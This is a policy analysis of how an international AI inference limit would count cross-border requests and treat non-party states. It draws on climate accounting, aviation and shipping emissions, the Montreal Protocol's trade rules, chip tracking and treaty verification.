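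One argument for making **the user's state** answerable is that the user supplies the purpose and receives the benefit. If the output does harm, the user is often the person who causes it, and the user's state can prosecute that person, which the other states may be unable to do. However, the user's state lacks evidence, because the provider and the host hold the records. To gather evidence on its own, a user's state such as Kenya would have to monitor its residents' internet traffic.

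For a ban on particular models or uses, the provider's state is the best first choice, because the provider has both control and evidence. For a cap on computing capacity, the host state should be answerable first if it has joined the agreement, since it can count the chips. If the host state has not joined, the duty should pass to the provider's state, so that moving chips abroad never leaves them without a responsible government. The user's state would deal with business customers and with people who cause harm.

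The agreement would have to say this explicitly. Each party could promise that no company incorporated or headquartered on its territory will run a prohibited model anywhere, have another company run it, or let a company it controls do so. This clause would put the duty on the parent company, so the United States would be giving orders to an American company and would not have to claim authority over a foreign one, the claim that failed in The Hague. Malaysia might still object if this closed a business in Johor, but its legal case would be weaker.

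States with secondary responsibility would need evidence from those with primary responsibility. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges parties to cooperate and give each other legal assistance. Under a similar clause for AI, Kenya could ask the United States for the provider's logs on a suspected attacker, without monitoring everyone else.

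## Whose allowance a cross-border request uses up

Suppose a treaty allows each party 80 units of inference a year, where a unit is an agreed amount of computing, such as a million chip-hours. To tell whether a party has exceeded its 80 units, the parties need an accounting rule that assigns every request to one state's total. A rule about which state is responsible for a breach can't replace the accounting rule, because the parties must apply the accounting rule first to establish whether there was a breach.

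### Three ways to count the same requests

The parties could count inference in three ways:

- **by chips**, towards the state where the data centre is;
- **by user**, towards the state where the user lives or the business customer operates;
- **by provider**, towards the state where the provider has its headquarters.

Suppose A and B are parties and C is not. Residents of A use 90 units in a year. A's own company serves 60 of them from data centres in A, and a company based in B serves the other 30 from data centres in C.

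| Counting rule | A's total | B's total | Outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chips | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| By user | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| By provider | 60 | 30 | 0 |

With an allowance of 80, A is 20 units below its limit if the parties count by chips or by provider, and 10 units above it if they count by user.

Each rule also misses something different. If the parties count by chips, A could close its last data centre, import all 90 units from C and report zero. If they count by user, a provider in A could serve everybody in C without using any of A's allowance. Counting by provider misses companies based in non-parties, and a company can move its headquarters.

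If each party chooses its own counting rule, the reported totals no longer match the actual total. If A counts by user and B by provider, they report 90 and 30 units, which makes 120, although only 90 exist, because the 30 units served from C are counted against two allowances.

Governments are more likely to undercount than to overcount. A's total is lowest when it counts by chips or by provider, and B's is lowest when it counts by chips or by user. Every combination of those choices gives A 60 and B zero, so neither total includes the 30 units.

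Parties can still combine the rules if they all apply them in the same order. A request would count towards the allowance of the state where the chips are, if that state is a party. Otherwise it would count towards the provider's state, and if that is not a party either, towards the user's. In the example, 60 would count towards A and 30 towards B. If the company serving from C were also based in C, the 30 would count towards A instead. No request would count twice, and every request would count unless the chips, the provider and the user were all outside the agreement. B might object that requests from A's residents use up its allowance, so the treaty could let A transfer some of its own allowance to B.

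### What each rule requires

| Counting rule | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| By chips | number of chips, their location and hours of use | hosts, whose buildings inspectors can visit |
| By user | computing used by each request, and the user's country | providers, resellers and employers |
| By provider | computing on all the chips a company owns or rents, worldwide | the provider and its hosts |

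Counting by chips needs the least data and no information about users. The other two rules need a figure for the 30 units in C, where the parties' inspectors cannot go. B's company would have to report that figure to A under the user rule and to B under the provider rule. B's authorities have more power over the company than A's do.

The records must also distinguish the service node that receives a request from the chips that process it. In Luo and Yang's model, the service node is near the user even if the chips are far away, so a record that shows only the node could make foreign inference look domestic.

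### The comparison with electricity

Governments have faced the same choice in counting greenhouse gases. A territorial inventory covers the emissions released within a country. A consumption-based inventory adds the emissions from making the country's imports and subtracts those from making its exports. For A's inference, the consumption-based method gives 60 + 30 − 0 = 90.

The secretariat of the UN climate convention compared the two approaches for traded electricity in a note (UNFCCC 1996). Four Nordic countries exchanged 18 terawatt-hours in 1993, about 5% of what they generated. Norway made more than 99% of its electricity from hydropower, while Denmark relied heavily on coal. If Denmark sold coal power to Norway, either country could count the emissions.

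Under the "generator option", Denmark would count the emissions from electricity it exported to Norway. The data already existed and the two governments had nothing to negotiate, but Norway would not have to account for electricity it used. Under the "bilateral agreement option", Norway would count the emissions, using information from Denmark. The secretariat saw no obvious way for an importing country to work out the figure alone. The two governments would also have to decide whether to calculate emissions from the actual power station or from a national average. An average gives too low a figure if the exporting country's regular supply is nuclear and it burns fossil fuel to produce the extra power for export.

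When a country imports inference, nobody can tell from an answer how much computing produced it. National greenhouse gas inventories generally use the territorial method, which counts emissions in the country where they occur. This works tolerably well for climate because nearly every state has joined the UN climate convention. An inference treaty with thirty members would leave far more activity outside its members' territory.

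### Fuel for ships and aircraft

International transport is the closest precedent for a request that involves several states. The UNFCCC describes ships that are owned in one country, registered in another, managed by a company in a third and crewed through an agency in a fourth. The companies that charter a ship may be based in yet another country.

In 1996, the convention's technical body, SBSTA, considered eight ways of allocating the emissions. It kept five for further work, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*.

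| Who would count the emissions | Main objection | Kept in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (countries report them separately) | some international body must control them instead | yes |
| Every country, in proportion to its national emissions | takes no account of how much a country flies or ships | no |
| The country where the fuel is sold | operators can fill up where fuel is cheap | yes |
| The country of the transport company, the registration or the operator | companies can re-register elsewhere | yes |
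| The country of the aircraft's or ship's departure or arrival, or both | needs data on each journey, and burdens countries with large hubs | yes |
| The country of the passengers' or cargo's departure or arrival, or both | nobody collected the data | yes |
| The passengers' country of origin or the cargo owner's country | needs even more data, most of it unpublished | no |
| The country in whose territory the emissions occur | misses emissions over international waters | no |

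The Danish agency thought that counting emissions by the origin of passengers and cargo best matched the principle that the polluter pays. SBSTA dropped this option, which is equivalent to counting inference by user, because of the data it required. AI providers could supply such data more easily than airlines could, because many already hold evidence of their customers' countries for tax purposes.

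Counting by territory works better for inference than for aviation, because a data centre is almost always in some country, while aircraft burn much of their fuel over international waters. Inference goes uncounted only when the country hosting the data centre has not joined the agreement.

### Why no option won

In December 2002, Denmark surveyed the other EU governments and the European Commission on the options. By the time of the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's report, only three respondents had ranked them, and each had a different first choice. The Commission preferred basing allocation on fuel sales for aviation and on the route for ships. Spain preferred using the airline's nationality. Austria wanted to give each airline and shipping company its own cap, without involving countries. Austria's idea might suit AI better than aviation, because there are fewer large AI providers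 than international airlines.

The allocation rule could also greatly change national totals. *Mitigation of CO2 emissions from international shipping through national allocation* (Selin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared five ways of assigning shipping emissions to countries. Ten countries would receive a clear majority of the emissions under each option, but not the same ten each time, and some countries' carbon budgets could grow a thousandfold or more. The study favours allocation to the shipowner's country as the most effective and equitable option, though governments facing such an increase would probably disagree about what is equitable.

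For aviation, however, the Danish agency reported that counting by fuel sales, aircraft route or passenger route gave most countries broadly similar results. The choice of counting method therefore cannot fully explain the deadlock. *Aviation and Shipping Emissions after Copenhagen*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment, describes a conflict of principles. The shipping and aviation bodies treat all ships and aircraft equally, whereas under the climate convention, rich countries are expected to do more than poor ones. In a UNFCCC draft from November 2024, the reference to these differentiated responsibilities was still in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed.

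SBSTA has not settled the matter. In November 2025 it agreed to consider the matter again in June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*.

### What happened to the emissions nobody counted

Countries calculate emissions from fuels used for international aviation and shipping but leave them out of their national totals. These emissions are therefore not covered by industrialised countries' reduction commitments under the UN climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, according to UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*. The protocol required those countries to pursue reductions through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

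Almost 12 years later, neither agency had agreed on a binding measure, according to Transport & Environment's *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol*. The IMO then adopted efficiency standards for new ships in 2011, and the aviation agency adopted an offsetting scheme for airlines in 2016.

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, but a worldwide price on its emissions is still not in force. IMO members approved a draft in April 2025 but postponed its adoption that October. They deferred it again on 4 December 2026, although most countries backed its core design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). Members instead approved the outline of a weaker text as the basis for further talks (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). Gao (2026),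 in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would now take effect in 2029, 32 years after Kyoto, with the first compliance period starting in January 2030.

The accounting gap is only part of the reason. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose mandatory carbon pricing for ships and would probably have resisted it under any counting rule. But no country's total included emissions from international shipping, so no government had to cut them to meet its target.

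A similar gap would do more damage to an inference limit, because a provider can send a request from London to Johor by changing its routing, while an airline cannot escape a cap by making a flight from London to Manchester international. If cross-border requests used up nobody's allowance, providers would have a strong incentive to send requests abroad.

Parties to an inference limit should agree on the counting rule before they agree on the allowances. A state that accepts an allowance of 80 units when its total is 60 will resist a later rule change that raises its total to 90. The EU raised a similar issue in 1999, when it pointed out that including transport fuel would change some countries' emissions considerably, so governments would have to allow for it when they set future targets.

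### GreenPassport's record for each request

Counting by user requires a figure for each request, or at least for each customer. Lu's GreenPassport, published in September 2026, is a method for producing such figures for carbon emissions when a model runs abroad. Each record includes:

- the size of the prompt and the length of the answer;
- the model, and the type of chip and server;
- the data centre and its electricity supply;
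- the network route;
- a comparable local service;
- supporting documents.

The method labels every input as measured, disclosed, estimated or missing. It then calculates:

*carbon* = *computer energy* × *building overhead* × *carbon per unit of electricity* + *network carbon*

In Lu's main example, a request with a 500-token answer uses 0.24 watt-hours. Cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.2. At 50 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity emits 0.0144 grams, and the network adds about 0.0004 grams.

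When the energy hasn't been metered, Lu estimates it from the model's size, the length of the answer, the chips and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). In the fitted formula, doubling the length of the answer doubles the energy, while doubling the batch size cuts the energy per answer by about 31%. Answering the same question can therefore use much more energy at a quiet hour, when batches are smaller, than at a busy one.

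Lu tested the formula on public measurements of models that were not used to fit it. The median error was 23.0%, compared with 52.6% for EcoLogits, an existing tool. EcoLogits was slightly better at ranking models from low to high energy use. GreenPassport's error rose from 18.9% for chat to 31.5% for code completion, and a range meant to contain 90% of the results contained 84.0%. The formula would probably be less accurate for commercial services, because the benchmark gives the batch size and covers only two kinds of chip, the H100 and B200.

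Lu also compared nine services for a buyer in the central United States. A hypothetical site in western China with clean electricity came out 88% below the local service. But when Lu varied the uncertain inputs, that site was clearly better in only 42.5% of cases.

Much of the uncertainty comes from what providers don't publish. Lu found that chip specifications and some model sizes are public, but providers less often disclose the energy used per request, how they route requests, the makeup of their hardware fleets or which sites serve the requests. OpenAI's chief executive has given an average of 0.34 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query, and Google has given a median of 0.24 watt-hours for a Gemini text prompt. Neither figure comes with details of the fleet, routing or mix of work behind it.

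### Using similar records for a quota

An inference quota could work without the electricity data, which would remove one large source of error. A rough count of operations requires only the number of tokens and the size of the model. A 500-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 70 trillion operations, plus those needed to process the prompt. Providers already record tokens for billing, but they often keep model sizes secret and would have to disclose them confidentially to an inspector.

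Shared chips make the division harder. Lu's standard method first subtracts the energy that the chips would use while idle, then divides the rest mainly according to the time spent reading each prompt and generating each answer. If a group of chips uses 100 kilowatt-hours, 30 of which it would have used while idle, the individual records add up to 70. Other methods can give different results for the same measurements. A treaty would need one method for everybody and a rule about whose allowance the idle energy uses up.

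Random errors matter less for a national total than for a single request because they largely cancel out over millions of requests, but a consistent bias remains in the total. If providers' records were all 20% too low, A's 90 units would appear as 72, below its allowance of 80.

The records would therefore work better for dividing a known total than for measuring it. Inspectors could measure 60 units on A's chips, and the provider's records would show how to divide them among the users' countries. An error in the formula that affected all requests equally would not change each country's share. In C, the parties have no measured total to divide, so they would have to rely on the provider's own evidence.

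Lu proposes checks for selective disclosure, such as looking for omitted operating periods and for energy figures that are implausibly low for the work done. GreenPassport rejects records that lack a required item. That is sensible for a green label, because a provider with incomplete records loses the label. Under a quota, however, rejecting a record would reward the provider by leaving the request uncounted. The treaty should instead count undocumented inference at a high default figure, so that providers gain by supplying the data.

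### What the records would reveal about users

Lu leaves privacy outside the method's scope. The records don't need the text of a request, but they would still contain personal or commercial information if they listed the account, time, country and length of each question and answer. A government could see when a journalist was working, or that a company's use of AI had tripled before it announced a product. Exact times and lengths can sometimes also hint at what a conversation is about.

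Governments don't need this detail to apply a quota. Each provider could keep the individual records and send every party a monthly total for its residents, broken down by model. Independent auditors could check a random sample on the provider's premises, and the provider could delete the records after the audit period. Small countries would need extra protection, because a single ministry or bank might account for most of a monthly total. Reporting their totals once a year, or rounding them, would reveal less about individual customers and make the overall count only slightly less accurate.

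## What parties can do about non-parties

Whichever counting rule the parties choose, their inspectors can't enter a data centre in a state that has not joined. The parties can control their trade with that state in chips, rented computing and model answers. Suppose the United States, China and Kenya have joined an inference limit and Malaysia has not. The parties could offer Malaysia a reason to join, refuse to sell to it, refuse to buy from it, or punish it.

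### Offering monitored access

The mildest measure is to offer non-parties a benefit for joining. Under the MIRI draft, a state that joins may own AI chips, buy more and keep running existing models, as long as inspectors can check how it uses them. Scher and colleagues count this as a positive incentive to join.

Companies in non-parties could also rent chips inside parties, where inspectors would monitor those chips like any others. This would let the parties monitor two of the four cross-border situations: foreign tenants renting chips, and providers in a party serving users abroad. It would not cover a fleet of chips already in Malaysia, or a user in Kenya who sends requests to it.

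Parties would give up more by making the offer under an inference limit than under the MIRI draft, which caps only training. If the parties count inference by chips, every answer that an American data centre sends to Malaysia uses up part of the American allowance. A government whose own companies were short of capacity would be reluctant to share it with outsiders. The treaty would have to set aside part of the allowance, for example 5%, that no party may use for its own residents.

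### Refusing to sell chips

Article VI of the draft sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between parties and a "presumption of denial" for sales to non-parties. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because a machine can keep producing chips for years. Even a sale between two parties would need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Non-parties would also need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, a category that includes the processors in current phones and laptops.

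A ban on chip sales to non-parties mainly addresses providers that want to move their fleets there. It also limits how much inference Malaysian companies can sell to Kenyans, because the companies can't expand. But it works slowly. If chips last five years and Malaysia's are evenly spread in age, 60% of them will still be working two years after sales stop. The ban also doesn't prevent smuggling, rental, or chip production by non-parties.

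### Refusing to rent chips or answer requests

A rental ban would stop Malaysian tenants from using chips in party countries. The US rule of November 2026 is a narrower version, aimed at companies from listed countries and backed by a threat of future export restrictions. A ban that applies to hosts in party countries would not stop a Kenyan company from renting chips in Johor. Kenya would need a rule for its own residents to prevent that.

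Refusing API service would apply to providers in a party that serve users in a non-party. It can take effect much faster than a chip ban. For example, Anthropic disabled two models within hours in June 2026. However, a refusal affects every ordinary user in the non-party, and many of them could switch to a provider outside the agreement or to a model with published weights.

Scher and colleagues would let non-parties rent chips and use APIs, and would ban either only if the parties needed to go further. This order makes sense for a cap on computing capacity. When a Malaysian start-up rents 1,000 chips in Ohio, it uses chips that inspectors have already counted. If the start-up can't rent there, it will look for a host in a non-party, where inspectors don't count the chips.

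Letting non-parties rent computing freely is harder to defend under a limit on particular models or uses. The draft's inspectors would check that a tenant is not training a prohibited model, but not what the tenant's model outputs to users. Hosts could instead require foreign tenants to accept the limit as a condition of the lease. Open rental also makes the chip ban a weaker reason to join, because a state that can rent all the computing it wants has less need to own chips.

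### Refusing foreign AI services

Parties could refuse to buy AI services from non-parties, though WTO rules on services would limit how they could do this. A refusal would cover the case of a user in Kenya, a party, who calls a model in Malaysia, a non-party. A provider that moved its hardware to Malaysia would also lose its home market. Malaysia could still run as much inference as it liked for its own residents and for other non-parties.

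Trade in goods leaves a further gap. A Malaysian manufacturer could use unlimited inference to design a machine part, then ship the part to Kenya. No AI service crosses the border, but the Kenyan buyer benefits from inference that the treaty would have restricted in Kenya.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To qualify, a state would have to adopt international standards in its own law and show that it can enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

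Trager and colleagues sketch standards that would require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. A licensed data centre could not supply computing to an unlicensed company or project. Negotiators could add an inference limit to these standards.

Civil aviation provides part of the model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines but does not punish anyone. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the organisation's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Governments that want their airlines to fly there therefore have a reason to comply.

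The MIRI draft's trade rules depend on whether a state has joined, while certification depends on what the state enforces. If Malaysia signed the MIRI draft but never inspected a data centre, another party would have to raise a dispute with the Executive Council. Under the certification plan, Malaysia would fail its next audit and lose access to markets.

Because the trade rules apply in both directions, certification could affect all four cross-border situations. However, it covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services. It also depends on identifying which products contain the work of uncertified AI, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

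### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a precedent for this part of the plan. *Article 4*, in the current text published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the protocol's rules on trade with non-parties. The rules cover the chemicals, products containing them, and products made with them but not containing them, each separately.

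| What a non-party might export | Rule in the protocol | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical itself | import ban, from 1990 for the first group | answers from a foreign model |
| A product that contains it, such as a refrigerator | import ban, once the parties had agreed a list | an app that calls a foreign model while it runs |
| A product made with it but not containing it, such as a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent | parties to decide by 1994 whether a ban was feasible | a machine part designed with foreign AI |

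In November 1993, the parties decided that it was "not feasible" to restrict imports of circuit boards cleaned with banned solvents "at this stage", and asked their technical panel to review the issue at regular intervals, according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*. The decision does not give reasons. One obvious difficulty is that a customs officer can find the chemical inside a refrigerator but can't easily tell whether a board was cleaned with a banned solvent.

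This problem is worse for AI. A machine part carries no trace of the model used to design it, and many more products will be made with AI than were ever made with CFC solvents. Design files also cross borders without passing through customs.

Trager and colleagues point to a partial remedy from forestry, where auditors follow certified wood through each company that handles it. They also note techniques for marking digital files and detecting changes to them. A cooperative supplier can use these methods to prove that it used approved AI, but they can't prove that a supplier in a non-party used no AI, because that supplier can leave out the mark. An inference limit should probably follow the 1993 decision by restricting AI services, and perhaps products that call a foreign model as they run, but not goods merely designed with AI.

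#### The exception for states that comply without joining

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds it "in full compliance" with the protocol's controls. The non-party must submit data to prove its compliance. It must also comply with Article 4, so it can't serve as a channel for trade with other non-parties. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a decision on applying this exception to Colombia.

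An inference limit would need a special arrangement for Taiwan, whose diplomatic status keeps it out of many treaties. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they note, but it accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a comparable arrangement for AI.

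The exception would also help a state that accepts the limit but objects to the treaty's politics. If Malaysia counted its chips, admitted inspectors and kept within an agreed allowance, the parties would lose little by trading with it. Doing so would also help them show that their trade rules are meant to reduce risk rather than punish outsiders.

Other paragraphs of Article 4 would also be useful. Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for each chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A similar rule for AI would mean that a state that accepted limits on training but not on inference would face trade restrictions only for inference. Paragraph 6 bars parties from giving new subsidies, loans or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce the chemicals. An AI version could stop governments from financing data centres in Johor while their own companies cut back. Paragraph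 7 exempts technology that reduces emissions, and the equivalent exemption would cover monitoring equipment and safety tools.

Trade bans alone might not bring every country into an AI treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which used trade bans, but it also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the original limits, and richer parties paid into a fund that covered many of the developing countries' costs. Industry also found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, whereas a company that needs a large amount of inference has no comparable substitute.

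### Sanctions

The most severe measures penalise the state itself. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Sanctions can extend to trade unrelated to AI, such as Malaysia's palm oil exports. They could put pressure on a government over any of the four situations, but they do not stop any requests unless the government gives in. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

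If such pressure fails, the draft allows parties, as a last resort, to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or attack data centres. Parties may take these "Protective Actions" only against activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. The draft presumes that aim when somebody trains a model above its caps without permission, but not when somebody runs inference. Serving more chatbot users than a quota allows would not justify them. Negotiators who copied this article into an inference limit would have to leave out the use of force or confine it to models that could cause a catastrophe just by running.

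### What parties can find out inside a non-party

To choose among these measures, the parties need to know what is happening inside the non-party, but they can't demand entry. Under the MIRI draft, a party must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, whereas the council can only ask a non-party for information.

Chip records are the best starting point, because most of the evidence is in the parties' own factories and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on detecting secret data centres. Chips are easier to track because few companies make them, while secret data centres are getting harder to detect because developers can increasingly spread a training run over many sites. The case for tracking chips is even stronger for inference,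 which needs only small groups of connected chips and so is easier to spread out.

The calculation is simple:

*missing chips* = *chips made* − *chips registered in parties* − *chips destroyed under supervision*

Suppose factories have made 10 million chips, the parties' registers list 9.5 million, and inspectors have watched the destruction of 300,000. That leaves 200,000 unaccounted for, which is the most that non-parties could have. But if the registers overcount by 1%, another 95,000 could be missing. The calculation also leaves out any chips that non-parties make themselves.

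The MIRI draft would require parties to update their registers at least every 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect chips already in use to be difficult to track, though inspectors could perhaps work out later where many of them are and who owns them.

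**Satellite images** can show large buildings, power lines and waste heat. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to other evidence, since a determined state could put a data centre underground or inside what looks like another kind of building. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes:

| Size in H100s | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | hard to hide |
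| 10,000 | intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | unclear |
| below 100 | may be quite difficult |

These estimates assume that intelligence services and, for smaller sites, local authorities cooperate, so detection is less likely inside a non-party. The range of sizes where detection is uncertain matters a great deal for inference, because a data centre in that range could serve millions of people without anyone outside the country noticing it. By the same calculation that gave 90 million answers a day for 758 H100s, 1,000 H100s could produce about 120 million a day from a 70-billion-parameter model.

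Intelligence work, such as recruiting informants and intercepting communications, can reveal more. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, and single out national intelligence as one that may work without the suspected state's cooperation. The other five are security features in chips, devices that tap data-centre networks, sensors that measure power and similar signals, interviews with staff, and whistleblower programmes. Whistleblowers can come forward without their government's consent, but a good programme includes regular contact with employees, which a non-party can prevent.

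States find it hard to check intelligence that another state shares with them. If the United States tells Kenya that Malaysia has a hidden fleet, Kenya may have to take its word. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on rivals such as the United States and China to watch each other. This arrangement is less reassuring when the suspect is a non-party that one of the rivals wants to protect.

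None of these methods shows reliably what the chips are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods needing no consent can reveal the broad shape of a state's activities, such as its investment in computing and power, but are "of limited use" for checking rules about computations. Spies may learn about one model or project, but are unlikely to have reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres run.

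Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort. Their methods would require inspectors to examine hardware and, in one version, to install devices in the data centre's network. A non-party would have to agree to this access. The exception for complying states could give it a reason to agree, because it could get chips in return.

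Parties can also gather some evidence as customers. If a service in Malaysia is open to the public, an investigator can buy an account and test whether the service's answers match those of a prohibited model. This would reveal little about how many other people use the service, and nothing about private services.

Under a capacity limit, parties could estimate roughly how many chips a non-party has and adjust their sales. If the limit were on models or uses, they would depend on luck, informants and openly advertised services to learn which models a non-party runs and what they are used for.

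### Objections and replies

**Restrictions on non-parties would harm poorer states that did not write the rule.** A country without large data centres would lose most of its AI services if parties stopped selling it chips, compute rentals and API access. Trager and colleagues reply that such a state could join with little burden because the international organisation could monitor companies on its behalf. They add that the organisation should help to spread safe AI technology and its benefits. Under the MIRI draft, members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so a small party outside the Council would owe no dues.

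These replies address the burden of inspections, which is small for a country with few chips, better than the burden of the limit itself. The help with technology is only a recommendation in Trager and colleagues' proposal, whereas participating states would write the trade restrictions into their own laws. The Montreal Protocol's combination of extra time and money is a better model.

**A chip ban would encourage rival chipmakers.** A state that can't buy chips has a reason to make them, and may be able to sell them to other non-parties. Scher and colleagues reply that the supply chain depends on too few companies to be copied easily. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. The ban on selling equipment would preserve these bottlenecks.

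This argument is convincing if all the states that control the bottlenecks join. It is much weaker if China stays out, because China is already developing its own supply chain. Letting non-parties rent computing helps, since it gives them less reason to spend years and huge sums on a chip industry. This is probably the best argument for keeping the rental ban in reserve.

Non-parties could free-ride by taking the business that parties turn away while still sharing in whatever safety the limit provides. Each party would also be tempted to keep trading with non-parties and leave enforcement to the others. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* discusses the same problem for a plastics treaty and proposes that negotiators consider banning imports of plastic materials and products from non-parties.

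Parties could make enforcement a condition of certification after some lead time, as Trager and colleagues describe. For example, if Kenya kept buying AI services from uncertified Malaysia after that, Kenya would lose its own certificate, and with it free trade in AI with every certified state. Enforcement would then be the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

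The arrangement depends on a few large markets. Trager and colleagues accept that it would need more political will to start, and that a key state's departure could lead one country after another to drop enforcement. If the United States left, for example, Kenya might well choose American AI over a certificate. Certification is therefore a good way to keep a broad coalition together, but it would work poorly without one.

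**Parties would coerce states that never agreed.** Customary law does not bind a non-party to the treaty's limit, and critics could say that trade bans impose the limit anyway through pressure. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so states may act in self-defence. That argument depends on the danger being catastrophic and imminent, and it justifies little action against a country that runs ordinary models above a quota.

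Most of the measures need only a more modest defence. A state that refuses to sell its own chips or buy a foreign service is controlling its own trade, subject to the trade agreements it has signed. It doesn't send inspectors abroad, and an exception for states that comply with the limit would let them keep trading without joining. Sanctions on unrelated goods are harder to defend, and the use of force is harder still.

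The MIRI draft also gives hesitant states a reason to stay out. Amendments take effect once the members of the Executive Council agree, and other parties can only make recommendations. A party that objects may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable every cluster above 16 H100s. A country that joined to keep its chips could lose them if it withdrew over a change made by two other governments. An inference limit would be easier to join if every party could vote on changes to the allowances.
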